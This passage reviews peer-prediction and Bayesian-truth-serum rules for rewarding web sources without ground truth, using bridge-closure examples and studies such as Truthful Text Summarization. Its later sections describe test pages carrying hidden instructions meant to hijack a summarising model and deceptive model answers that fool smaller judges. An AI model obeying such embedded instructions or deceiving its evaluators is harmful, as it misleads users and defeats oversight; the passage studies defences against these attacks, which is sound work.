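On average, each determinant is proportional to 0.25 · 0.57 − 0.09 · 0.09 = 0.134 in Case A. Scrambling multiplies this by d · e, as before. Because the two groups contain different claims, the average product of the two determinants is proportional to (0.134 · d · e)². Squaring removes the sign, so the producer's best choice is d = 1 (or the full swap, d = −1), whatever the peer does. For a question with C possible answers, the rule needs 2C claims.

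Four claims are enough for the guarantee, but the contract is expensive. The payment is zero unless both producers write exactly one "closed" and one "open" in each group. To cover the 8 cents that four calls cost, the payer needs a scale of $1.11 in Case A and about $96 in Case B. More claims help. With twenty claims in Case A, the calls cost 40 cents and the payer would owe at most $1.71.

*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) proves that a rule needs at least 2C claims if its expected payment satisfies the data-processing inequality, is zero for unrelated reports, and is not zero everywhere. The expected payment from a fixed number of claims is a polynomial in the probabilities of the report pairs, with a degree no higher than the number of claims, and any polynomial that meets these conditions has a degree of at least 2C. Shannon's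 measure contains a logarithm, so no payment based on a finite number of claims equals it on average. The many-claim rule needs only three claims because it has a weaker guarantee and assumes that honest reports are positively related.

The same paper finds a limit when sources write in different formats. If one site rates the traffic on the bridge from one to five and another says only whether it is busy, the first site's expected payment is always zero under any such rule. The payer would have to convert both to the same set of answers before scoring them.

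The determinant rule can also rank sources. Kong proves that if at least three sources give informative reports and their errors are independent given the truth, then the difference between two sources' expected payments is proportional to the difference in how closely their reports track the truth. A payer could therefore, in principle, find out which sites are more reliable about bridges without calling the highways office.

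### Cues that cost nothing

These guarantees assume each producer has only one signal about each claim. In practice, anyone can see many things about a claim without checking it. Suppose all producers write "closed" when the bridge's name has an odd number of letters, and half the names do. They always match on the same bridge and match half the time on different bridges, so the many-claim rule pays them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Honest checkers in Case A earn 0.27 and pay for their calls. The data-processing inequality still holds, but the signal the producers are faithfully reporting is the number of letters in the bridge's name.

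Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this problem is unavoidable for rules that don't use prior knowledge of the odds. Such a rule depends only on the pattern of reports, so if a free cue produces the same pattern as the costly check, both earn the same reward, and producers who use the cue save the cost of checking. Every such rule therefore has settings in which all producers would rather report the cue. Dasgupta and Ghosh avoid this result only because, in their model, producers who make no effort have no shared cue to report.

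Producers could coordinate on a bridge's reputation without any arrangement, whereas they would have to arrange a convention about spelling. Suppose half the claims concern a rural bridge that closes on 20 percent of Saturdays, and half concern a swing bridge that closes on 80 percent. Calling to check gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. Under the many-claim rule, producers who write "open" for the rural bridge and "closed" for the swing bridge without calling earn 0.50, while those who call and report honestly earn 0.32.

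Auditing some of the claims and using peer scores for the others is a possible remedy, but it usually takes more ground truth than audits alone, as the example of the two bridges shows. Suppose the payment scale is $1 and the payer scores audited claims by the same rule, with the highways office's log in place of the peer. On an audited claim, an honest checker earns 40 cents and a producer who relies on reputation earns 30.

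If the payer pays a flat fee for unaudited claims, it has to audit 20 percent of claims, because 20 percent of the 10-cent difference covers the 2-cent call. If it pays a peer score instead, producers who all rely on reputation earn 50 cents on each unaudited claim, 18 cents more than an honest group would. The group as a whole then earns more by being honest only when audits cover at least 71 percent of claims, because the audits have to offset that 18-cent advantage as well as the cost of the call.

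The proof in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* covers all the rules of this type that its authors knew of: agreement rules, many-claim rules and, under a condition on the scoring rule, rules that also require forecasts. It assumes that everyone sees the same free cue. It also counts only audits and ignores the size of the rewards, which suits grades or badges better than money. A payer who knew about the two kinds of bridge could compare rural bridges only with each other, so their reputation would no longer help. The result is weakest where the payer can remove the obvious cues and producers have no way to agree on an obscure one.

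### How paid people played

*Trick or Treat*, a 2014 study by Gao, Mao and colleagues, reported the first controlled experiment on whether people settle on honesty under such rules. It recruited more than 3,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each player played a child who had received one candy from a house on Halloween. The house was one of two types, which gave out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. A clown asked which candy the player had received, couldn't check the answer, and paid according to how it compared with the other players' answers. Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each player earned $1 plus their average reward per round, which was between 10 cents and $1.50.

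One example payment rule in the paper pays each player $1.50 when both claim one candy and $1.20 when both claim the other. If their claims differ, a player gets 10 or 30 cents. Players who both report honestly earn 91 cents on average, less than if they both always claimed the same candy. Under rules like this, most players ended up doing the latter.

Other rules in the experiment were meant to remove this temptation. With four players, the payer can pay the most to a player who agrees with the majority but not with everyone. If all four claim the same candy, each gets only 15 cents, against an expected 50 cents for honest play. Such rules stopped players from all making the same claim but didn't make them honest. Yet when 411 people played alone without peer prediction, most told the truth consistently. Gao and colleagues concluded that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes about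 as much effort as strategic play.

In the experiment, seeing the candy cost nothing and players had no outside reason to lie. A web producer has to pay for a phone call to check a fact, and may gain from a false claim, as a ferry company with seats to fill might. An answer system therefore can't count on the honesty shown by people who played alone. Playing many rounds with the same group also made it easier for players to coordinate than if the payer had picked a new peer each time. The experiment used only single-claim rules, so its results don't show how people would respond to the many-claim rule, under which always giving the same answer earns nothing.

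In three other experiments, cited in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, people did report truthfully under peer-based rules. Shnayder and colleagues note that at least one of them had many possible answers, which makes it harder for people to settle on the same uninformed one. Web pages can also give many different answers, so they are closer to that experiment than to the choice between two candies.

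### Scoring text with a language model

The rules so far need reports that fall into a few categories. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends peer prediction to prose by returning to Miller and colleagues' original method, which required the payer to know how likely each peer report was, given the producer's own. A language model can estimate this for free text because it assigns a probability to any text that might follow another. The payer gives the model one person's review and pays that person more when the model assigns a higher probability to the peer's review.

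One review may help predict another for trivial reasons, such as a similar style or the same facts copied from a summary. A page about the bridge that correctly names the river would help predict most other pages about it. Lu and colleagues therefore have a language model rewrite and summarise the reviews before scoring them. A second version of their rule rewards only what a review adds beyond a synopsis of the item, such as the abstract of a scientific paper. Under that version, a page gets no reward for naming the river if the synopsis already does.

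They tested both versions on reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and the first version also on restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp. Degrading a review in any of three ways lowered its average score on both data sets. On the ICLR papers, human reviews scored highest on average, followed by GPT-4's reviews and then GPT-3.5's. The version with the synopsis penalised the machine-written reviews more heavily.

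This is good evidence that the scores track something useful, but nobody in the test earned money from them, so nobody had a reason to tailor their writing to the scoring model. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, whose reviews might predict a human expert's review much better. The formal guarantee is that effort and honesty form an approximate equilibrium when the language model's predictions are accurate enough. That guarantee no longer applies if a producer can find texts that mislead the model.

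### Rewarding models for helping to predict each other

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the same idea to language models that answer questions. Several models, the participants, answer each question. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer twice, once without help and once after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is

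log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer),

added up over all pairs of participants and all experts. The reasoning is that someone who knows more can often predict the mistakes of someone who knows less, but not the reverse. A person who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where others will go wrong.

In the main training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was told to deceive. The expert, SmolLM-135M, had only 135 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for each participant. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. The researchers first damaged a model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer scores, without being given the correct answers. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy. It recovered less when a language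 model judged the answers directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues measured how well each kind of score distinguished honest participants from deceptive ones. When the participants were 5 to 20 times larger than the judge, direct judging did worse than random guessing, because the deceptive answers fooled the judge. Peer scores became more reliable as the gap widened, and worked even when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. They also improved with more participants. An answer system has to assess far more pages than it could practically examine with its best model, so a scorer that uses a small model and is hard to fool would be valuable. However, peer scoring took more computing than direct judging, with one run over the whole question set taking 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30.

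The method's theory requires the participants and the expert to share the same prior beliefs. Qiu and colleagues relax this by proving that honesty remains an approximate equilibrium if there are many participants and experts and their differing beliefs come from the same population. This condition fits models trained on similar data better than sources as different as a newspaper and a ferry company. Their theorems also show only that a participant does not gain by deceiving alone. In the training experiment, three of the four participants had no instructions to deceive, but one fabricator might produce most of the pages on a question about an obscure bridge. The paper has some first results on participants who deceive together, but leaves that problem open.

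## The Bayesian truth serum: rewarding answers that are more common than expected

Miller and colleagues' rule works only if the payer already knows how each finding should change what a producer expects the others to report. In 2004 Dražen Prelec, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed getting this information from the respondents themselves. Under his rule, the Bayesian truth serum, each respondent gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The payer rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, whether or not the majority gave them.

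### An answer and a forecast

Suppose many producers check whether the bridge is closed on Saturday. Each sends the payer a report, "closed" or "open", and a forecast of the share of producers who will give each answer. For each answer, the payer works out the actual share x and the typical forecast y. The typical forecast is the geometric mean, the number whose logarithm is the average of the forecasts' logarithms. A producer's information score is

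ln (x / y)

for the answer they gave, so it is positive if that answer is more common than forecast and negative if it is rarer. The prediction score is

Σ x · ln (f / x),

where f is the producer's own forecast for an answer and the sum runs over all the answers. A perfect forecast scores zero and any other scores less. The total is the information score plus α times the prediction score, where α is a positive weight that the payer chooses.

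In Case B, producers whose check came back "closed" forecast that 38 percent of reports will be "closed", and the others forecast 32 percent. If the bridge is closed, 70 percent of the checks come back "closed".

| | Actual share | Typical forecast | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge closed: "closed" | 70% | 36% | +0.66 |
| Bridge closed: "open" | 30% | 64% | −0.75 |
| Bridge open: "closed" | 30% | 34% | −0.11 |
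| Bridge open: "open" | 70% | 66% | +0.06 |

In this example, even a producer who found "closed" believes there is only a 21 percent chance that the bridge is closed. Producers still do best to report what they found, because each producer's signal is also evidence about the others' signals. A producer who found "closed" expects 38 percent of the others to have found it too. Those who found "open" will forecast only 32 percent, which pulls the typical forecast below 38, so the producer who found "closed" should expect that answer to be more common than the group forecasts. By the same reasoning, a producer who found "open" expects "open" to be more common than the group forecasts.

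A source that gets a "closed" signal has an expected information score of +0.05 if it writes "closed" and −0.11 if it writes "open". A source that gets an "open" signal has an expected score of +0.02 if it writes "open" and −0.08 if it writes "closed". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and the payer doesn't need to know the odds.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that with α = 1 the scores always add up to zero across the group. Honest producers therefore earn nothing on average, and the payer has to add a flat fee to cover the cost of checking. But if everyone else is honest, a producer who skips the call, writes "open" and forecasts 34 percent for "closed" has an expected total of −0.055, so a payment scale of 36 cents makes the 2-cent call worthwhile. The logarithmic scoring rule needs 66 cents with the highways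 office's log. The scale here is smaller because a large honest group reveals the truth about as well as the log does, and a check improves both the producer's answer and the forecast. This isn't a real saving, though, because a hundred producers would make a hundred calls about one bridge. If they all wrote "open" without calling and forecast that everyone would, they would also average zero and would save the cost of the calls.

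### Truths that the majority misses

The same comparison can help an answer system decide which answer to accept. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predict.

Suppose a bridge closes at short notice on 20 percent of Saturdays. When it does, only 40 percent of sources find the notice, and when it doesn't, 5 percent wrongly report a closure. On a Saturday when the bridge is closed, 60 percent of sources write "open", so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. But sources that write "closed" forecast that 28 percent of sources will do so, and the others forecast 10 percent, for an average of 17 percent. The actual share is 40 percent, so "closed" is surprisingly popular and the rule picks it. When the bridge is open, only 5 percent write "closed"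 against an average forecast of 11 percent, so the rule picks "open".

Prelec and colleagues illustrate the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, and expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outvoted. "No" therefore gets more votes than forecast, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer.

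Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve this problem in general. The paper constructs two questions, and on both, two thirds of people vote yes, the yes voters are 67 percent sure, and the no voters are 83 percent sure. The right answer is no to one question and yes to the other, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. But people's forecasts of the vote differ between the questions. On average, they expect 81 percent to vote yes where no is right and 42 percent where yes is right.

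Their experiments covered 490 items: US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. The surprisingly popular rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting overall and 48 percent fewer on state capitals. It made only 14 percent fewer on general knowledge, partly because most forecasts were between 40 and 60 percent and so rarely overturned a majority. The art results are closest to the bridge, since both involve rare events. The average professional had a 30 percent chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority vote did so only 10 percent of the time. Each professional allowed for the rarity of expensive art, and majority voting counted this same consideration once for each voter. The rule in effect required only about 25 percent of votes for a high price.

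In theory, the rule is guaranteed to select the best answer given the respondents' evidence. If all the sources rely on the same outdated timetable, the rule can't correct the error.

### What the rule assumes

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium needs three main assumptions. Respondents must have a common prior, meaning the same beliefs before anyone checks. They must update impersonally, so that everyone with the same signal reaches the same conclusion. There must be so many of them that one report hardly changes the shares. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 such rules, notes that published survey data often show that respondents have very different priors. A common prior is doubtful for sources too, because a newspaper that has covered the bridge for years starts with different beliefs from a travel site.

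The need for many respondents matters most for obscure claims. With only three producers, honesty is no longer the best strategy in Case B, even if the other two are honest. A producer whose check came back "open" expects an information score of +0.42 from writing "closed" and +0.11 from writing "open", because their own report is a third of the total, enough to make the rare answer look surprisingly common.

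Witkowski and Parkes solved this for yes-or-no questions in 2012 with the robust Bayesian truth serum, which works with three or more respondents. The payer takes a second producer's forecast, raises it if the first producer wrote "closed" and lowers it by the same amount if they wrote "open". The payer then scores the adjusted forecast against a third producer's report with the quadratic rule. An honest report from the first producer moves the forecast toward the true chance that the third found "closed". Suppose the second producer found "open" and forecast a 32 percent chance of "closed". The true chance is 34 percent if the first producer found "closed", because the two signals cancel out, and 31 percent if the first also found "open". A separate score rewards each producer's own forecast.

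In 2013, Radanovic and Faltings extended the guarantee to questions with more than two answers. They later designed a version that penalises inconsistency between a respondent's answer and forecast. Lehmann lists this version as needing neither a large group nor a common prior. These improvements usually make the rules more complicated.

### Whether people answer more honestly

Many experiments have reported that the Bayesian truth serum makes people more honest, but most of them tested a simpler method suggested by Prelec, in which researchers tell respondents that honesty will maximise their rewards instead of explaining the scoring. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. It works only if respondents believe the claim, and the claim is true only if the other respondents are honest and the mechanism's assumptions hold. In at least one study, honest respondents did not maximise their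 expected rewards.

The intimidation method works fairly well. In experiments that Weaver and Prelec published in 2013, people said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Some earned a little for each name they claimed to know, and they claimed more of the invented names. Telling people about the truth serum almost eliminated this effect. In another experiment, people who had to give real money donated 44 percent of their earnings. People who were only asked what they would give said 77 percent without the truth-serum instructions and 47 percent with them.

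Barrage and Lee got a weaker result in 2010 when students voted on donations to public goods. About 40 percent voted yes when the donation was real, and 81 percent did when it was hypothetical. With truth-serum instructions, 66 percent voted yes to the hypothetical donation. The instructions affected only women and inexperienced respondents. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that the instructions removed the bias for only one of the goods. Baillon and colleagues found in 2022 that truth-serum payments and instructions did not change people's answers about their own health, well-being and language knowledge, though they slightly reduced the tendency to accept a pre-selected answer.

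There is little evidence about the effect of the scoring itself. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people were not told that honesty would be rewarded and saw only their scores after each question. They claimed to recognize fewer invented names as the survey went on, which suggests that they learned from the scores. In a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues, people reported coin flips and dice rolls and earned more for reporting certain results. The instructions reduced cheating, but adding score feedback had little further effect.

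Professional producers would probably respond less to a reassuring statement and more to the payments. A publisher paid on thousands of claims can compare its income from different kinds of reports, as publishers in Google's pilot already do. The experiment most relevant to them in Lehmann's review tested peer betting, a simpler relative of the truth serum in which people bet on how others will answer. The researchers explained the payments in full and gave no hint that honesty was best. Participants could do a dull, unpaid task to get more evidence before answering. Those in the peer-betting group did so more often than those paid a flat fee, but less often than those who bet on the verified truth.

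### Where the forecasts would come from

A web page may state that a bridge is closed, but it doesn't forecast how many other pages will agree. An answer system that used the Bayesian truth serum would therefore have to ask producers for these forecasts, estimate them with a language model, or use the frequency of past reports instead.

Asking producers for forecasts leaves Prelec's rule unchanged, and a website dashboard like the one Google uses for its pilot could collect them. But the payer would have to collect both answers and forecasts before anyone published, because a producer who can read the other pages first can forecast each answer's share almost exactly. If everyone did this, no answer would be much more common than forecast, and the information score would be close to zero whatever anyone wrote.

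Forecasts give producers another way to manipulate the answer. Prelec and colleagues warn that a respondent could help an option win by forecasting a dishonestly low share for it, and suggest paying truth-serum scores to discourage this. Those payments may be too small to deter a producer with something to gain. Suppose the bridge is open and six of twenty producers write "closed", including the ferry company. If the company forecasts 0.1 percent for "closed" instead of 38, it lowers the typical forecast from 34 to 25 percent, and "closed", at 30 percent, becomes surprisingly popular. The company loses about 1.4 points of prediction score, or 52 cents at a 36-cent scale, which is far less than $200 in fares. An answer system can defend itself partly by using an ordinary average of the forecasts to choose its answer, since the same false forecast would lower that average only from 34 to 32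 percent.

*A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) applies Prelec's rule to a group that must divide a joint reward. Each member rates the others and predicts how the rest will rate them. An answer system could divide a revenue share among publishers this way, but they would need to know each other's work well enough to judge it.

If a language model supplies the expected share, producers don't have to forecast it and can't submit a false forecast. Before seeing the pages, the model would estimate what share of sources would report a closure on an ordinary Saturday. The payer would then score each answer by the logarithm of its actual share divided by that estimate. But honest reporting now depends on the estimate being accurate. In Case B, it remains an equilibrium only if the estimate for "closed" is between about 32 and 38 percent. If the model puts it at 5 percent, perhaps because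 web pages rarely mention closures, every producer does best to write "closed" whatever the check shows. In Case A, where checks are reliable, any estimate between about 12 and 78 percent works. The model therefore has to be most accurate on surprising claims with unreliable checks, which also have the least text to learn from.

The peer truth serum uses past frequencies, which cost less and are easier for producers to verify. They have the same narrow margin for error, as the Thursday storm forecast showed. Two studies that Lehmann reviews, one of students grading each other's work and one of paid online workers, found that versions of the peer truth serum improved the data slightly but significantly. An answer system could use past frequencies for routine claims, such as weekly closures, and use a model to adjust them after news such as a storm warning.

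### Surprising answers from language models

Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, tried a version of this idea on the answers of one model at a time. For each answer, he divided the probability the model assigned to it after the question by the probability the model assigned to it after only a question mark, then chose the answer with the highest ratio. He used GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, which are now outdated.

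On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, the smallest LLaMA-2 model was right 34 percent of the time when it chose the most probable answer and 58 percent when it chose the most surprisingly likely one. But accuracy in the misinformation category fell from 75 to 8 percent. In the categories that got worse, the best answer to many questions was "I have no comment", which is likely after almost any question. The method also did badly on tautologies, such as whether all real numbers are real numbers, because it penalises plain answers even when they are right.

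In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) replaced Prelec's respondents with five open models. They asked each model for 25 answers to yes-or-no questions and for forecasts of how language models would answer. Neither the surprisingly popular rule nor majority voting consistently improved on a single answer. On 35 very hard questions, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 80 percent of the time. The rule needs a minority who know the truth and expect others to miss it, and such a minority was rare among the models. The models were much better at predicting what other models would answer than at judging what was true.

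This is less discouraging for using a language model as the forecaster, because the truth serum requires forecasts of what others will report, not of what is true. But the study measured forecasts about models, and forecasts about newspapers and ferry companies may be worse.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Majority Voting* why the rule can do worse than a simple vote. In their setting, the models' errors are independent given the truth, each model does at least as well as guessing, and the researchers shuffle the answer options so that no option is likelier in advance. These conditions leave no shared bias to correct. When a model gives an answer, the forecast that others will give it rises, so the correct answer gets the highest forecasts and the largest deduction. Ai and colleagues estimate the forecasts from how often the models agreed on past questions, without knowing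 the correct answers. Their inverse rule uses the forecasts each model would have made had it answered differently. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, it was right 90.0 percent of the time, against 89.3 percent for a majority vote. A second method, which estimates each model's accuracy from the agreement pattern and gives better models more weight, reached 90.4 percent.

Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* found that truth-serum scoring of four models on 871 code reviews was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, but reduced calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 21 to 32 percent. An answer system could use this scoring to decide how firmly to word a reply.

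The truth serum has done better as a training reward. Mytsyk and colleagues used it to reduce sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with the user. For each true-or-false question, with a user pressing one view, they sampled a group of answers from one model, each with a forecast of how the group would answer. They then rewarded the answers by Prelec's rule, without using the correct answers. Training cut how often the model changed its answer under pressure from 23 to 4 percent and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80 to 93 percent. The peer truth serum worked as well, but the robust version of Witkowski and Parkes did not. The researchers conjecture that the method works because rarer answers earn higher rewards. The reward draws out what the model already believes, so it can't correct a wrong belief.

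Models often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Yet for 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right.

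This is also a problem for web sources, since many producers now write pages with the same few models. Suppose the bridge is open, 30 producers phone the highways office, and 70 publish a model's mistaken report that it is closed. With the odds in Case B, 9 of the 30 who phone will also report "closed", so 79 of the 100 pages will say "closed". If everyone makes the forecast they would make after an independent check, the typical forecast for "closed" is 37 percent. The producers who repeat the model's mistake then score +0.76 each, and those who phoned and correctly reported "open" score −1.10.

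## Rewarding sources with visibility: two tested designs

An answer system can reward its sources with exposure instead of money by using their scores to decide which pages enter the answer and how high they rank. This needs no contracts or billing. Researchers have built and tested two such designs. Truthful Text Summarization (TTS) leaves out sources whose claims do not fit well with those of other sources. Verifiable-content rewards (VCR) moves a page up or down according to how its producer has revised it.

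### How Truthful Text Summarization works

Jiang and colleagues designed TTS for questions where the answer system has no record to check against. Suppose a driver asks about the bridge, and the search returns seven pages, including one from the local newspaper. The system scores the newspaper in four steps.

1. A language model drafts an answer from the other six pages.
2. The model splits the draft into single factual claims, such as "the bridge closes at 6 a.m." or "the ferry runs all day".
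3. For each claim, the model records whether each page supports it, contradicts it or takes no stance.
4. A formula compares the newspaper's stances with those of the other pages and produces a score.

The system does the same for every page, drops those that score below a threshold, and writes the final answer from the rest. Because the claims come from other pages, the newspaper can't arrange to be judged on easy ones. Drafting a separate answer for each page would be slow, so in practice the system splits the pages into two random groups and judges each group on claims drawn from the other, which takes only two drafts.

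The formula is the many-claim rule from "Scoring a source against other sources", with stances in place of reports. It subtracts agreement on different claims from agreement on the same one. A page that takes no stance on a claim can't match anyone on it. The system averages the result over all the claims and all the other pages. The expected score is

2π(1 − π) · α · η · M.

Here π is the share of claims that are correct, and α is the page's coverage (the chance that it takes a stance on a claim). The page's informativeness, η, is the chance that it supports a correct claim minus the chance that it supports an incorrect one. M is the average of coverage times informativeness across the other pages.

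In Case A, a source that checks and reports honestly has an informativeness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If every source does this and addresses every claim, the expected score is 0.42 · 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.27, as under the many-claim rule. If every page addresses only half the claims, the expected score falls to 0.067. Producers who check but reverse a share φ of the stances multiply their expected score by 1 − 2φ. Producers who don't check have an informativeness of zero, and so an expected score of zero, whatever stances they report.

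### What the theorems promise

In the model, a producer earns a fixed benefit if the system includes its page, and pays the cost of checking. Once the page passes the threshold, a higher score adds no benefit.

The first theorem applies as the number of claims grows without limit. If the threshold is above zero but below an honest page's expected score, an honest page almost certainly passes, and a page whose producer did not check the claims almost certainly fails. Honesty is then strictly better than an uninformed strategy and at least as good as any other, though a page that misreports a few claims can also pass and may do equally well.

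The second theorem rules out larger lies. The designer chooses the smallest share of reversed stances worth deterring and sets the threshold halfway between an honest page's expected score and the best score a page can expect after reversing that share of its stances. With enough claims, honesty is then strictly more rewarding than reversing that share or more. The theorem doesn't cover smaller shares, which Jiang and colleagues consider too close to ordinary noise to matter.

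A third theorem says how many claims are enough. If w is an honest page's expected score, φ the smallest share of reversed stances to deter, v the value of inclusion and ε the gain from lying that the designer will tolerate, the main condition is

number of claims ≥ 4.5 / (φw)² · ln(2v/ε).

Jiang and colleagues conclude that a moderately large number of claims is enough. But in their own test on Natural Questions, described below, honest pages scored about 0.107 on average. With that score, a φ of one half, and a tolerance of a tenth of the value of inclusion, the formula requires about 4,700 claims. Deterring a producer who reverses only a tenth of the stances takes 25 times as many. The formula covers the worst case, so a real system might need far fewer, but an answer about one bridge contains a few dozen claims at most. The guarantee therefore suits producers judged over many questions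 better than those judged on a single answer.

Jiang and colleagues also analyse a lottery in which the chance of inclusion rises in a straight line with the score. Honesty is then strictly the best strategy with as few as three claims, provided that the other pages are informative on average and inclusion is valuable enough. The drawback is that the line can't be steeper than one half, because scores can range from −1 to 1 and the chance must stay between 0 and 100 percent. At that slope, a page that scores zero is included half the time.

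In Case A, the lottery would include an honest page 63 percent of the time and an unchecked one 50 percent of the time, so a 2-cent check pays off if inclusion is worth about 15 cents or more. In Case B, the chances are 51.4 and 50 percent, so the check pays off only if inclusion is worth at least $1.39. Jiang and colleagues prefer the threshold because good and bad pages got clearly separate scores in their experiments.

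### The tests on model-written pages

Jiang and colleagues presented TTS at the ICLR conference in 2026 and tested it on two sets of questions. They used 1,100 questions from Natural Questions, which pairs real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. The other set, ClashEval, has 1,299 questions on news, names, places, years, drugs and records. For each question, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, write seven pages. Four were faithful rewrites of the reference answer in different styles, and one was a short, correct summary. A deceptive page supported a wrong answer with at least 15 invented details, and an adversarial page supported the same wrong answer and contained instructions meant to take control of the summariser. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then carried out every step of TTS.

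| Correct answers | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary of all seven pages | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Summary told to use only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Summary rebuilt from claims that most pages support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| TTS | 72.3% | 77.1% |

Five of the seven pages contained the right answer, but the other two were enough to make most of the ordinary summaries wrong. Using the larger model for every step didn't help. On a sample of 300 questions from Natural Questions, the ordinary summaries were still right only 22.7 percent of the time. Both models are old, and a current one might resist the embedded instructions better, in which case TTS would improve the summaries less.

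On average, the faithful pages scored about 0.107 on Natural Questions and 0.095 on ClashEval, above the threshold of 0.06, while the deceptive page scored 0.016 on both. The short, correct summary averaged 0.039 and 0.053, so TTS would usually have dropped it. Judging by the formula, this is probably because a page that answers in a line or two takes a stance on few claims. A source that phones the highways office and publishes "closed Saturday, 6 a.m. to 4 p.m." could fail in the same way, while a long page that restates everything passes. TTS therefore gives producers a reason to pad their pages with facts that other pages also cover.

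The threshold can also exclude honest sources when nothing is wrong with any page. In Case B, honest pages that address every claim score only 0.029. If all the pages are accurate, nearly all the claims drawn from them will be correct, which makes 2π(1 − π) small. When 97 percent of claims are correct, even perfect pages that address every claim score 0.058 and fall below the threshold. Jiang and colleagues describe the score as robust to such imbalance because a page's general tendency to support claims cancels out, but the factor 2π(1 − π) remains. They suggest setting thresholds by type of question but leave that to future work.

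### Four pages that contradict everything

A further test on ClashEval combined a few honest pages and one adversarial page with four uninformative pages. Each uninformative page contained an instruction telling the model to report that the page contradicted every claim. A majority rule, which scored pages by how often they took the most common stance, gave the uninformative pages scores above 0.9 and the honest pages scores below zero. Under TTS, the uninformative pages scored almost exactly zero because they agreed with each other as much on different claims as on the same claim. The honest pages scored about 0.03. TTS answered 74.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 9.5 percent for the majority rule and 7.7 percent for a summary of all the pages.

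Jiang and colleagues had lowered the threshold to 0.01 for this test. At the usual 0.06, the honest pages would have failed on average, because uninformative pages lower everyone's score by reducing M. An honest page that scores 0.107 against six others would fall to 0.058 if five uninformative pages joined them and the claims stayed the same. The uninformative pages can't get into the answer, but they can push honest pages out unless the threshold adjusts.

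### Real web pages and the cost per question

Jiang and colleagues had to create most of their test material because, they explain, few producers yet write pages specifically to influence AI answers. They also ran a small case study on a published collection of questions with conflicting web pages. Only 43 questions had at least three truthful pages and one that disagreed. For each, they added hidden instructions to an inaccurate page and, where necessary, had a model write another deceptive page.

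TTS raised the share of correct answers from 46.3 to 65.9 percent, or about eight more questions. Telling the model to follow the majority lowered it to 29.3 percent. The scores separated the pages much less clearly than in the main tests. The truthful pages averaged between 0.049 and 0.065, the deceptive page 0.047 and the page with hidden instructions 0.021. Three of the four truthful averages were below 0.06. Most of the natural conflicts came from outdated facts or small differences, such as a full date against a year. A check with a language model found about 23 percent of the original labels doubtful. The study supports TTS as a defence against hidden instructions, but hardly tests whether it distinguishes careful producers from careless ones.

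Running TTS on seven pages costs about 7 cents per question at commercial prices, mostly for comparing pages with claims. The same amount would pay for 70 page fetches at Cloudflare's minimum price. Jiang and colleagues suggest running TTS on a sample of questions and using the results to build a reputation for each source.

### Five premises

The theorems assume that the claims about a question are independent. But one phone call can settle whether the bridge closes, when, and which way traffic goes, and if the duty officer is confused, all three claims are wrong. Thirty claims may then provide no more evidence than ten independent ones. Jiang and colleagues reply that the assumptions are an idealisation, and that a practical system only needs to make manipulation harder and less rewarding. In their tests, which met the assumptions only approximately, TTS still reduced the influence of the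 bad pages.

The model also assumes that a producer follows the same reporting rule for every claim. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, shows how Kong's determinant-based rule can fail without this assumption. Two people who answer yes, no, yes, no, whatever they have found, each earn 1, while two honest people whose signals always agree earn an average of one quarter. TTS blocks this trick because producers publish before the claims exist and the system shuffles the claims. Producers would need a pattern tied to the claims' content, such as the free cues discussed earlier. Frongillo also proves that honesty remains a best response for anyone whose peers treat all claims alike.

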